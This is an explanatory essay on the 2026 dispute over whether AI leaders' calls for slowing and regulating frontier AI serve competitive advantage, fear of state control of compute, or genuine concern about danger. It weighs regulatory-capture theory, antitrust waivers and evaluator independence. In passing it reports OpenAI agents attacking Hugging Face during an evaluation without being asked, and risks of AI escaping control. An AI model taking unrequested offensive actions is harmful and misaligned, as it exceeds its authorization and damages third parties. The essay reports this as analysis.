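# Motives behind calls to restrict AI: slowing rivals or fear of state control of compute

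## What the dispute is about

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow how fast it makes AI models more capable. Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, backed him. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told the two men to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for Washington. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he wrote that if they did not, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

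Regulatory capture is regulation that an industry, or part of it, obtains or shapes for its own benefit at the public's expense. Sacks had already made this charge in August, and Amodei (2026) remarked in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that set off the September exchange, that Anthropic's support for regulation had long drawn the same charge. The exchange settled nothing, and on 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls and Sacks renewed his objection. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *AI leaders beg*, a column for the news site Axios that Ya Libnan reprinted, that eleven weeks had by then passed since the first essay without a new law.

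The people who want limits on AI include company heads, but also researchers, elected politicians and independent writers, who often want stricter limits. The dispute is about what motivates all of them.

### Models and the computing power behind them

Much of the argument is about hardware. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes it as a stack of hardware, software and infrastructure. The hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were originally designed for video games but suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Programmers need special software to use them, and Nvidia's GPUs require Nvidia's own, called CUDA. Each server holds several chips, and a data centre houses the servers with their cabling and cooling.

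A model like those behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, repeatedly comparing the model's prediction of the next word or fragment with what actually came next and adjusting the weights slightly. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a user's request. Training a leading model uses a great many chips at once. A single answer takes far less computing, but the answers to millions of users add up, so a company needs data centres both to train the model and to run it.

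Compute matters politically because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites over a decade of evidence for the "scaling laws" that describe this relation. If they continue to hold, whoever has the most chips has a large advantage in building the strongest system. Chips are also physical objects, so a government can count them, buy them or stop them at a border, which it cannot easily do with an idea or a file.

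A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. This year's frontier model may be unremarkable in two years, so lawmakers who want to regulate only frontier models need a way to define which models they mean. They often use a threshold, a level of training compute, spending or revenue below which the rule does not apply.

Most frontier AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify these open-weight models. The developer cannot take back a published model, and users can remove its safeguards. Safety advocates therefore worry about downloadable models even when they are small, as Ya Libnan's reprint of the Axios column mentions. Opponents of regulation see the same models as a check on the largest companies. Amodei agreed only in part, answering in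 August that open models still take compute to train and run.

### What "restricting AI" covers

People who speak of restricting AI may have any of several quite different measures in mind:

- Disclosure laws make developers reveal their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, is an example.
- Testing before release adds a power to say no. Under the legislative proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei compares the arrangement to the way the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.
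- Limits on the speed of development act earlier, inside the company. In November Amodei urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build its successor, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.
- A ban on superintelligence would rule out one kind of system altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September. Their bill, which Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules.
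- Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or model access abroad. The United States applies them to sales of frontier chips to China.

These measures affect different people. A disclosure law requires developers to do some paperwork and give up some secrecy. A ban would prohibit what the leading companies are trying to build. Chip export controls restrict foreign buyers and the American firms that would have sold to them, but not American model developers. Someone can therefore strongly support some of these restrictions and oppose others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for speed limits and firmness on export controls, but calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar responded that evening that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for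 AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. A motive that explains one of these requests well may explain another poorly, so any claim about motives has to specify who wants which restriction.

### Three explanations

The competitive explanation is that people call for restrictions on AI mainly to hold back rivals. In Sacks's version, Anthropic plays on fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and so gets rid of start-ups and open-source competitors (as summarized by Kahn, 2026, in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

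On the danger explanation, people who call for restrictions do so mainly because they believe AI itself may cause severe harm. The harm might come from a system that escapes its makers' control, or from a criminal or terrorist who uses one. Amodei gave two such reasons for his change of mind in September. One was recursive self-improvement, the growing ability of AI to build the next generation of AI. The other was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, although nobody had asked them to.

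According to the state-compute explanation, people call for restrictions mainly because they fear that a government, foreign or domestic, will control decisive amounts of compute. They worry about how that government would use AI, even if the AI works exactly as intended. Amodei, for example, expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also worries about governments at home, and imagines an automated drone army obeying unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse.

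The explanations are compatible, and all of them can be true of a single speaker, as Amodei illustrates. His June essay contains a plan for testing dangerous models, a plan to deny chips to adversaries, and a list of limits on what the American state may do with AI. He adds that companies, too, can grow powerful enough to capture a state, and that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with AI alone. He also runs a business that gains if its rivals fall behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. The November essay appeared two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

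The word "mainly" is therefore crucial to each definition. Hardly anyone denies that Amodei has a commercial interest, or that a person with a commercial interest can also be frightened. The disagreement is about which motive is decisive, meaning that the speaker would stop asking for the restriction without it.

A company can also have selfish reasons for caution other than slowing its rivals. In the same September post, Sacks suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic face heavy product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers prefer predictable models anyway. Either reason could lead a company to slow down without trying to hold back competitors, so evidence that a company profits from caution does not by itself show that motive.

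Besides slowing rivals and fear of state power, advocates of restriction repeatedly give a third motive, the danger of advanced AI itself. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would halt much of their employers' most advanced work. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in support of it that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The independent writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants more caution than Anthropic practises and finds even the standard it aspires to "woefully inadequate". These people have no obvious competitor to hold back, and none of them is talking about state control of compute.

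Anyone who leaves the stated reason off the list of possible motives is assuming, before looking at any evidence, that the speakers are insincere. Stated motives can still be false, and company heads have more reason than most to present an interest as a principle.

### Two meanings of "fear of regulation"

Talk of fear in this debate conflates two opposing attitudes. Some people call for regulation because they fear AI or whoever may come to control it, while others fear the regulation itself.

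Sacks belongs with the latter. He argued in August that a federal agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Models would wait in line for approval, he wrote, while China accepted no such constraint. His deeper objection, Kahn reports, is that he and his allies think frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", whereas Amodei thinks it is too powerful to spread widely. They worry that permits would put AI in the hands of the state, or of the state and a few favoured companies. The investor Gavin Baker said Anthropic had such a vision, in which only the company and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI. He based this on a remark that people he trusted had attributed to Amodei, but Anthropic flatly denied that Amodei made it.

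People on both sides of the dispute fear state control of AI. This fear can lead someone to ask for export controls to keep compute from a foreign government, or for limits on how their own government uses AI, but it can also lead someone to oppose a licensing agency. The state-compute explanation applies only to people who ask for restrictions because of this fear. Sacks's fear of centralisation may be well founded, but it explains why he resists the rules, not why Amodei proposes them.

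A person can hold both fears at once. The June proposal would let the government block dangerous models, but Amodei wants that power limited to the four named risks, with protections against political favouritism. He also rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

### Motive, effect and merit

Why someone proposes a rule, whom the rule would benefit, and whether the rule is good are separate questions. Participants in the dispute often confuse them, usually by inferring that a rule is bad because its proposer's motive is doubtful, or that the motive is doubtful because the proposer would benefit.

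It is hard to reliably infer the motive behind a rule from its effects, or its effects from the motive. If a testing requirement costs every developer the same fixed sum, a large company will bear it more easily than a small one, whether the rule's author is worried about bioweapons or market share. A company could also lobby for a rule purely to injure a competitor, and the rule might still prevent accidents.

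Kahn, who edits AI coverage at Fortune, uses restaurants to distinguish regulation's effect on competition from its merit. He concedes that large chains probably find it easier than family restaurants to comply with food safety rules, and that regulation may somewhat limit the number of restaurants. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them, and he argues that the public is better off with the rules. The analogy is open to dispute because a frontier model costs vastly more than a restaurant and very few companies build one. Still, his argument addresses the right question, whether the rules benefit the public, and doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

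Neither Karpf nor Noah fits a division into believers and cynics. Karpf separates motive from merit, granting for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine but still asking whether the AI industry should be permitted to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

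In August, Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture mostly by discussing the effects of the rules Anthropic supports. He said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and advantage smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. If that is right, it weakens the claim that the rules would protect Anthropic from small competitors. It does not show why Anthropic supports the rules or whether they would make anyone safer.

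Motive bears on merit in one situation, when the case for a rule rests on facts that only the proposer can see. Sacks told Amodei and Altman "I don't see what you see in the lab" in his September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. When outsiders have to take a company's word for how dangerous an unreleased model is, the company's reasons for speaking affect how far they should believe it. The character of the person who raised the alarm matters much less once independent evaluators can examine the model.

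## The case that restrictions protect the leading companies

In the 1970s and early 1980s, economists explained why a company might want the government to regulate its own business. People who now accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of this motive draw on that work, sometimes citing it by name.

### Why a company might want regulation

George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. A government can pay companies subsidies, keep out rivals, suppress substitutes for their products and fix their prices. In return, an industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need. Customers pay higher prices, but each of them loses so little that few notice, while a handful of companies with millions at stake have a strong reason to organise.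 Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use it to control the entry of new competitors.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why a company might like a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs competitors more, they will charge more or produce less, and the company can then raise its own price. A price war is a much riskier way to hurt a competitor, because the company that starts it loses money at once and recovers it only if the competitor gives up. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if every rival stays in business.

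Suppose a leading company sells a product for $10 that costs it $6 to supply. It makes $4 on each unit and sells 100 units, for a profit of $400. A new rule then adds $1 to its unit cost and $3 to its rival's, and the market price rises by $2. The leader now sells at $12 what costs it $7, so it makes $5 on each unit it still sells. If it keeps all its sales, its profit rises to $500. It can even lose some customers to the higher price and come out ahead, as long as it sells more than 80 units. In general, if the leader made a margin of m on each unit before the rule, it gains when

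(m + price rise − its own cost rise) × new sales > m × old sales.

The result depends on three conditions, each open to dispute in AI. First, the price has to rise by more than the leader's own cost. If customers can switch to a supplier the rule doesn't cover, such as a foreign company or a free model they run themselves, the price may rise by only 50 cents, and the leader loses 50 cents on every unit. Second, the leader must not lose too many sales, and the higher its margin, the smaller the drop in sales that wipes out its gain. If it had been making $9 a unit before the rule, losing more than a tenth of its sales would have left it worse off. Third, and most important, the rule has to burden the rival more than the leader. A rule that binds only the leader raises the leader's costs and helps the rival.

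The example also assumes that the rule raises the cost of each unit. An annual audit fee is the same however much a company sells, so a rival that pays it and stays in business has no new reason to raise its price. A fixed cost like this therefore helps the leader mainly by driving competitors out or discouraging new ones from starting.

Neither theory explains why the public would put up with such rules. The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American states ban liquor sales on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, profit from these bans because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Baptists support the bans on moral grounds, without needing any contact with the bootleggers, and give politicians a respectable public reason for the law.

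Yandle's argument can hold even if the Baptists are sincere and right about the harm of Sunday drinking. It gives observers a reason to examine the details of a rule, because the profiteers care most about the details. A bootlegger wants the state to stop legal sales on Sunday but does not want a law that actually stops people from drinking.

### The airline precedent

Critics of AI regulation often cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that controlled American airline routes and fares from 1938. In a September column on Townhall, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson wrote that the board approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. He disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude had written most of the column, so its claims need checking, but earlier sources support this one. Stigler made the same observation in 1971, and Stephen Breyer's *Regulation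 and Its Reform* (1982) reports that the board received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic industry between 1950 and 1974 and granted none.

Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with the fares it regulated. Michael Levine (1965), in *Is Regulation Necessary?*, found that travellers could fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco for less than half of what the regulated airlines charged between Boston and Washington, a trip of similar length.

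The airlines did not get rich, however. George Douglas and James Miller (1974) showed in *Economic Regulation of Domestic Air Transport* that airlines which could not compete on price competed on service. They added flights until many planes flew half empty, and so spent much of what the high fares brought in. Congress ended the board's control over entry and fares in 1978, over the objections of most of the big airlines. Regulatory capture can evidently last for decades, but the companies behind it may gain less than they hoped and can lose those gains entirely.

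The board could keep out a new airline unless the airline showed that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. Congress gave safety regulation to a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, in 1958 and left it there when it abolished the economic controls. Amodei likens his plan to the safety agency, and his critics liken it to the board. The text of the proposals supports Amodei's comparison, since officials could block a model for being dangerous but not on the grounds that the market already has enough models. The critics can answer that an official who wants to protect an incumbent could use danger as a pretext. A standard as vague as "unacceptable risk" could be used to keep out competitors, as "convenience and necessity" once was.

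### The accusation, from 2023 to 2026

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought Yandle's idea into the AI debate in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, in a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). He describes the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI endangers humanity, and the bootleggers as company heads who would make more money if regulatory barriers protected them as a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He adds that anyone who is paid a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

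Andreessen said on a podcast that summer that big companies want a barrier that forces anyone in the AI business to keep "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Fortune, 2023). His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has since built a lobbying operation on this argument. Its essay on what it calls the precautionary empire presents this political work as defending builders against a well-funded effort to tilt the market. The firm invests in start-ups, so by his own reasoning Andreessen has a bootlegger's financial interest in the absence of rules.

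In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also reports his claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Sacks had some basis for singling Anthropic out. It was the only major AI company to back California's SB 53, and it had repeatedly opposed a federal bill to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm held a stake in it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, sided with Sacks.

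Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 with his "DMV for AI" remark. His post of 13 September contains most of the specific arguments that critics have used since. In it, he accuses Amodei and Altman of pretending that they need an antitrust exemption, a regulator to replace product liability, and permission to slow down, and that their preferred evaluator is independent.

Vice President JD Vance made a similar complaint that week. In an interview quoted by Townhall, he said that if the companies were building Frankenstein, they should stop, and should not "come to the government and say, 'We need regulation'". He also objected to what he called a "one-world governance structure" for AI. Amodei had asked for less than that. The last step of his plan is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. Vance also said that companies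 could not get the tools they wanted to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. That complaint is about access to a product, and it doesn't depend on why Anthropic supports regulation.

Amodei's essay of 30 November drew the same accusation within hours. One X user, quoted by Hot Air, retitled it "We Must Regulate My Competition" and said it aimed to slow competitors enough for Anthropic to stay ahead. Another said that Anthropic had missed its schedule and wanted a law forcing competitors to wait until it caught up. The first joke makes sense only if Anthropic is ahead, and the second only if it is behind. It would be odd for the leading company to want a speed limit that binds whoever is in front, though such a limit would help a company that had fallen behind.

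Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a more careful objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He argued that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that companies with large legal teams end up writing the rules aimed at them. This is a small-scale version of Stigler's theory, and it does not depend on Amodei's motives, because an industry can capture an agency ten years after a sincere reformer creates it.

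### Fixed costs

The most common economic argument is that compliance costs burden large companies less. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends half. Erickson's column contrasts audits with product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic a substantial amount. On this view, the leading companies would gladly accept inspections in place of lawsuits.

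Amodei argued in August that the rules he supports spare small companies. He said that SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million, and that the federal testing Anthropic has argued for would be more rigorous for frontier models than for others. He slightly overstated the SB 53 exemption. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, but a smaller company that trains a model above the law's compute threshold must still publish a report on it and tell the state about serious incidents.

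Lawmakers can also build the exemption for small companies into a law's basic design. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A start-up would then stay exempt even if training costs fell enough for it to afford a powerful model.

Critics doubt that Anthropic's drafts match its public statements. According to a passage reproduced by Hot Air, the company's lobbyists have circulated sample legislation in Congress that defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, while today's frontier models use about 10^27, a hundred times as much. The passage is correct that the threshold is 10^26 in California and New York and 10^25 in the European Union. The alleged threshold in the draft is harder to verify because the document circulated privately, and it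 would matter less if the draft also exempted companies with little revenue. If the draft sets the threshold at 10^25 and has no such exemption, Amodei's assurance that his proposals fall on frontier companies is wrong.

The fixed-cost argument has another weakness as an account of motive. Anthropic's competitors in building the most capable model are OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which can all afford lawyers and would not be ruined by an audit fee. By Erickson's own figures, Meta earned more than $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic lost at least $10 billion between 2021 and 2025, so a fixed cost would be a lighter burden for Meta. The argument is stronger if Anthropic is really worried about companies that do not yet exist, or about the many small firms that build on published models. How strong it is depends on the measured costs of compliance and the position of open-weight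 developers.

Amodei has since taken a position on liability that Sacks and Erickson said he was avoiding. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he argues in the November essay that existing civil liability should stay in place, and that a company which obeys every AI regulation should still pay for damage caused by its lack of due care. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. A company willing to accept inspections in exchange for protection from lawsuits would ask for the opposite on both points. Regulation might still give such a company some protection, since American courts generally accept compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, though not as proof of it.

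### The antitrust exemption

In the second step of Amodei's September plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that parts of this were "legally challenging" and wrote that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations between competitors.

Regulators reacted with hostility. The following Tuesday, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said the regulations would be barriers to entry protecting the incumbents. Aidan Gomez, co-founder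 of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described what companies had sought from Congress and regulators as a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had spoken of a narrow one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* found resistance among lawmakers too.

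The cartel argument is stronger than the argument about fixed costs because it holds even if no rival is harmed. Frontier companies spend enormous sums to avoid falling behind one another. If they all agreed to release new models less often, each could spend less on the next model and earn money from the current one for longer. Customers would wait longer for better products and pay more for existing ones. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a cartel would also let its members slow down without losing ground to one another.

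Several people answered that the companies don't need an antitrust waiver. Antitrust experts pointed to legal doctrines and to official statements that competitors may share information about cybersecurity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. If they are right, Amodei asked for a privilege he did not need, which looks bad for him.

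But the law treats talking about safety differently from agreeing to slow down. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains the difference under the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels. Courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn others automatically, including price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output. A court could easily classify a joint promise to develop AI more slowly as a restriction of output, and a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. Companies that jointly fund safety research while each decides its own timetable would face much less legal risk.

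The Supreme Court considered a safety defence of this sort in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court rejected the defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that anyone who believes competition itself is harmful in some industry should ask Congress for an exemption. This makes asking for an exemption much less suspicious in itself, because someone who sincerely believed that AI companies must slow down together would have to ask for one, or for a law.

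The antitrust exemption may still be a bad idea. The companies could use permission to discuss the pace of development to fix prices or divide customers, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was for safety or profit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that lawyers were still debating in November whether cooperation on safety needs special protection. By then, Amodei's proposals had moved towards legislation. If Congress imposes a waiting period on every frontier developer, the companies won't need an exemption to agree on one themselves. That would reduce the danger of a private cartel but leave Le Pogam's worry about who controls the regulator.

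### Who pays the evaluators

Amodei's plan depends on outside evaluators who would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check that the company keeps its safety commitments. In September he gave the example of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided and how dangerous they might be. Sacks told him to stop pretending that METR was independent "when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The commercial worry is that a friendly evaluator would approve Anthropic's models and delay those of its competitors.

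METR's staff do have ties to AI companies, though these extend across the whole industry. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) traces METR to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and her colleagues include former employees of both companies and of Anthropic. Few people know how to test a frontier model without having worked for a company that makes one. Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as his precedent, has the same problem.

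METR states that donations fund its work, apart from a small contract with the European Union's AI office, and that it has accepted no funding from AI companies. It cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs for its tests. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

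The bans on money from companies and from their employees don't cover a donor who owns shares in an AI company. METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, in 2021, names Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. Erickson's column wrongly says that Dustin Moskovitz, who also took part, led the round. Tallinn's role gives Sacks a more direct link between an Anthropic investor and METR than the one the column describes.

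A more elaborate claim about Moskovitz spread widely in September. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares fund METR through his foundation, Good Ventures, and the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation but said it had not evaluated whether it was true. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the organisation had not received them. METR's published list of funders names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds that collect from many donors. Coefficient Giving does have a personal connection to Anthropic, because one of its co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's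 president and Dario Amodei's sister.

These links justify concern about independence. They are weaker evidence of a commercial scheme, because people who fear AI would also give to safety research and invest in the company they consider most careful. Tallinn co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk in 2012, nine years before he invested in Anthropic. His worry about AI cannot have started as a way to protect those shares, though owning them might influence his judgement now.

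The terms of access also limit what a captured evaluator could do for Anthropic. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools in October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the safety nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. It says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but does not say the same of their funders.

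Anthropic's June framework would require the rest of the industry to use at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. Hot Air's summary of the November essay says evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. METR would therefore have no guaranteed role. Most of Sacks's objection would disappear if an agency assigned the evaluators and refused any whose donors held shares in a frontier company. Amodei could add the rule about donors to his proposal without reducing safety, and his critics could sensibly ask for it.

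### The stock-market listing

Hot Air puts Anthropic's valuation at about $1.5 trillion for its November listing. Erickson had predicted the motive in September, arguing that a barrier built and staffed by taxpayers is the cheapest advantage available to companies that have never made an annual profit. New shareholders will pay more for a company whose position looks secure.

A stock market listing also gives a company reasons to keep quiet, because few companies want to tell investors that their product may be catastrophic and that the next version will be late. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the share sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports. The shares rose 5 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to the same article. This rise does not show that investors expect regulation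 to be profitable for the company, though someone who already suspects Amodei could read it that way. The shares had just finished a volatile first week of trading, and a single day's movement has too many possible causes.

Anthropic backed SB 53 more than a year before it listed its shares, and Amodei asked the Senate for regulation in July 2023, so the listing cannot have caused those positions. It might have affected how hard he pressed them in the autumn of 2026, or which measures he chose to emphasise.

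### Slowing down alone

Sacks's most effective argument, the one behind his "go ahead", is that a company that will slow down only if the law slows everyone else seems to care more about its position than about the danger. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly on frontier intelligence", and the two companies say their lead is widening.

The reply is that a company that slows down alone is soon overtaken, and the danger then comes from someone else's model. In the November essay, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay.

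The duopoly is also less secure than Sacks suggests. According to Freedom Bunker, Google has released four frontier models since the middle of October and claims that the latest ranks first on an independent index of coding ability. Critics of Amodei supply more evidence against Sacks. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, and Hot Air, which says that China is "breathing down our necks", cites a Chinese model that trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 0.6 points on one index. If competitors are that close, a leader that slows down alone gives the world very little extra time. A critic would therefore have trouble arguing both that the leaders could safely stop by themselves and that China is about to pass them.

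Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for Amodei and Altman "to agree not to build it". Two companies acting together would certainly delay it longer than one acting alone. But an agreement between the two leading competitors to hold back a product is the kind most clearly at risk under the Sherman Act, and in the same post Sacks told them to stop asking for relief from that law.

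A frightened company and a greedy one face the same incentives here. Suppose two companies both think the best realistic outcome is for both to slow down. Each would still do better by racing while the other slows, and would do worst by slowing while the other races, so both race unless something binds them both. Two companies that fear an accident are in this position, and so are two cartel members who want higher prices but expect each other to cheat. Either pair would refuse to act alone and would ask the government to enforce the bargain. Refusing to slow down alone is therefore poor evidence for Sacks's conclusion, and asking for a binding rule is equally poor evidence that Amodei is sincere.

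A cartel wants to hold back the companies that are catching up, because they are the ones who would undercut it. Amodei said in August that he would prefer pacing that restrains only the very best models and leaves challengers free to close the gap, which would hurt Anthropic as long as it leads. His November principles, as Mynavi News describes them, apply to companies with AI at or near the frontier, so they could also bind challengers. For example, a challenger might be three months behind the leader when a law requires a 90-day wait before a company can use a new model to improve the next. The challenger can catch up if the wait binds only the leader, but it stays three months behind if the wait binds both.

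Amodei believes that a careful company can pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, and he says in the November essay that this works best when the company is in the lead. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead several times for the sake of its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A sceptic will notice that, until then, his theory always gives Anthropic a public-spirited reason to stay ahead.

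## The case that the warnings are sincere

Amodei's theory suits Anthropic, but many people with no stake in the company share the fear behind it. They worry about the four dangers named in Anthropic's June proposal: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. They fear automated research partly because AI could do so much of the building of its successors that people would no longer understand those systems.

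The evidence is better for some of these dangers than for others. In June, Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that frontier models already threaten the security of banks and critical infrastructure. He was more tentative about other risks, saying that biological risks "may soon follow" and that the risk of models acting on their own "may not be far behind".

The companies differ on how far AI is already building AI, but less than their wording suggests. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Three days earlier OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". He meant AI systems that independently produce one generation after another, and he agreed that agents could already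 do some research tasks that take a skilled person several days.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

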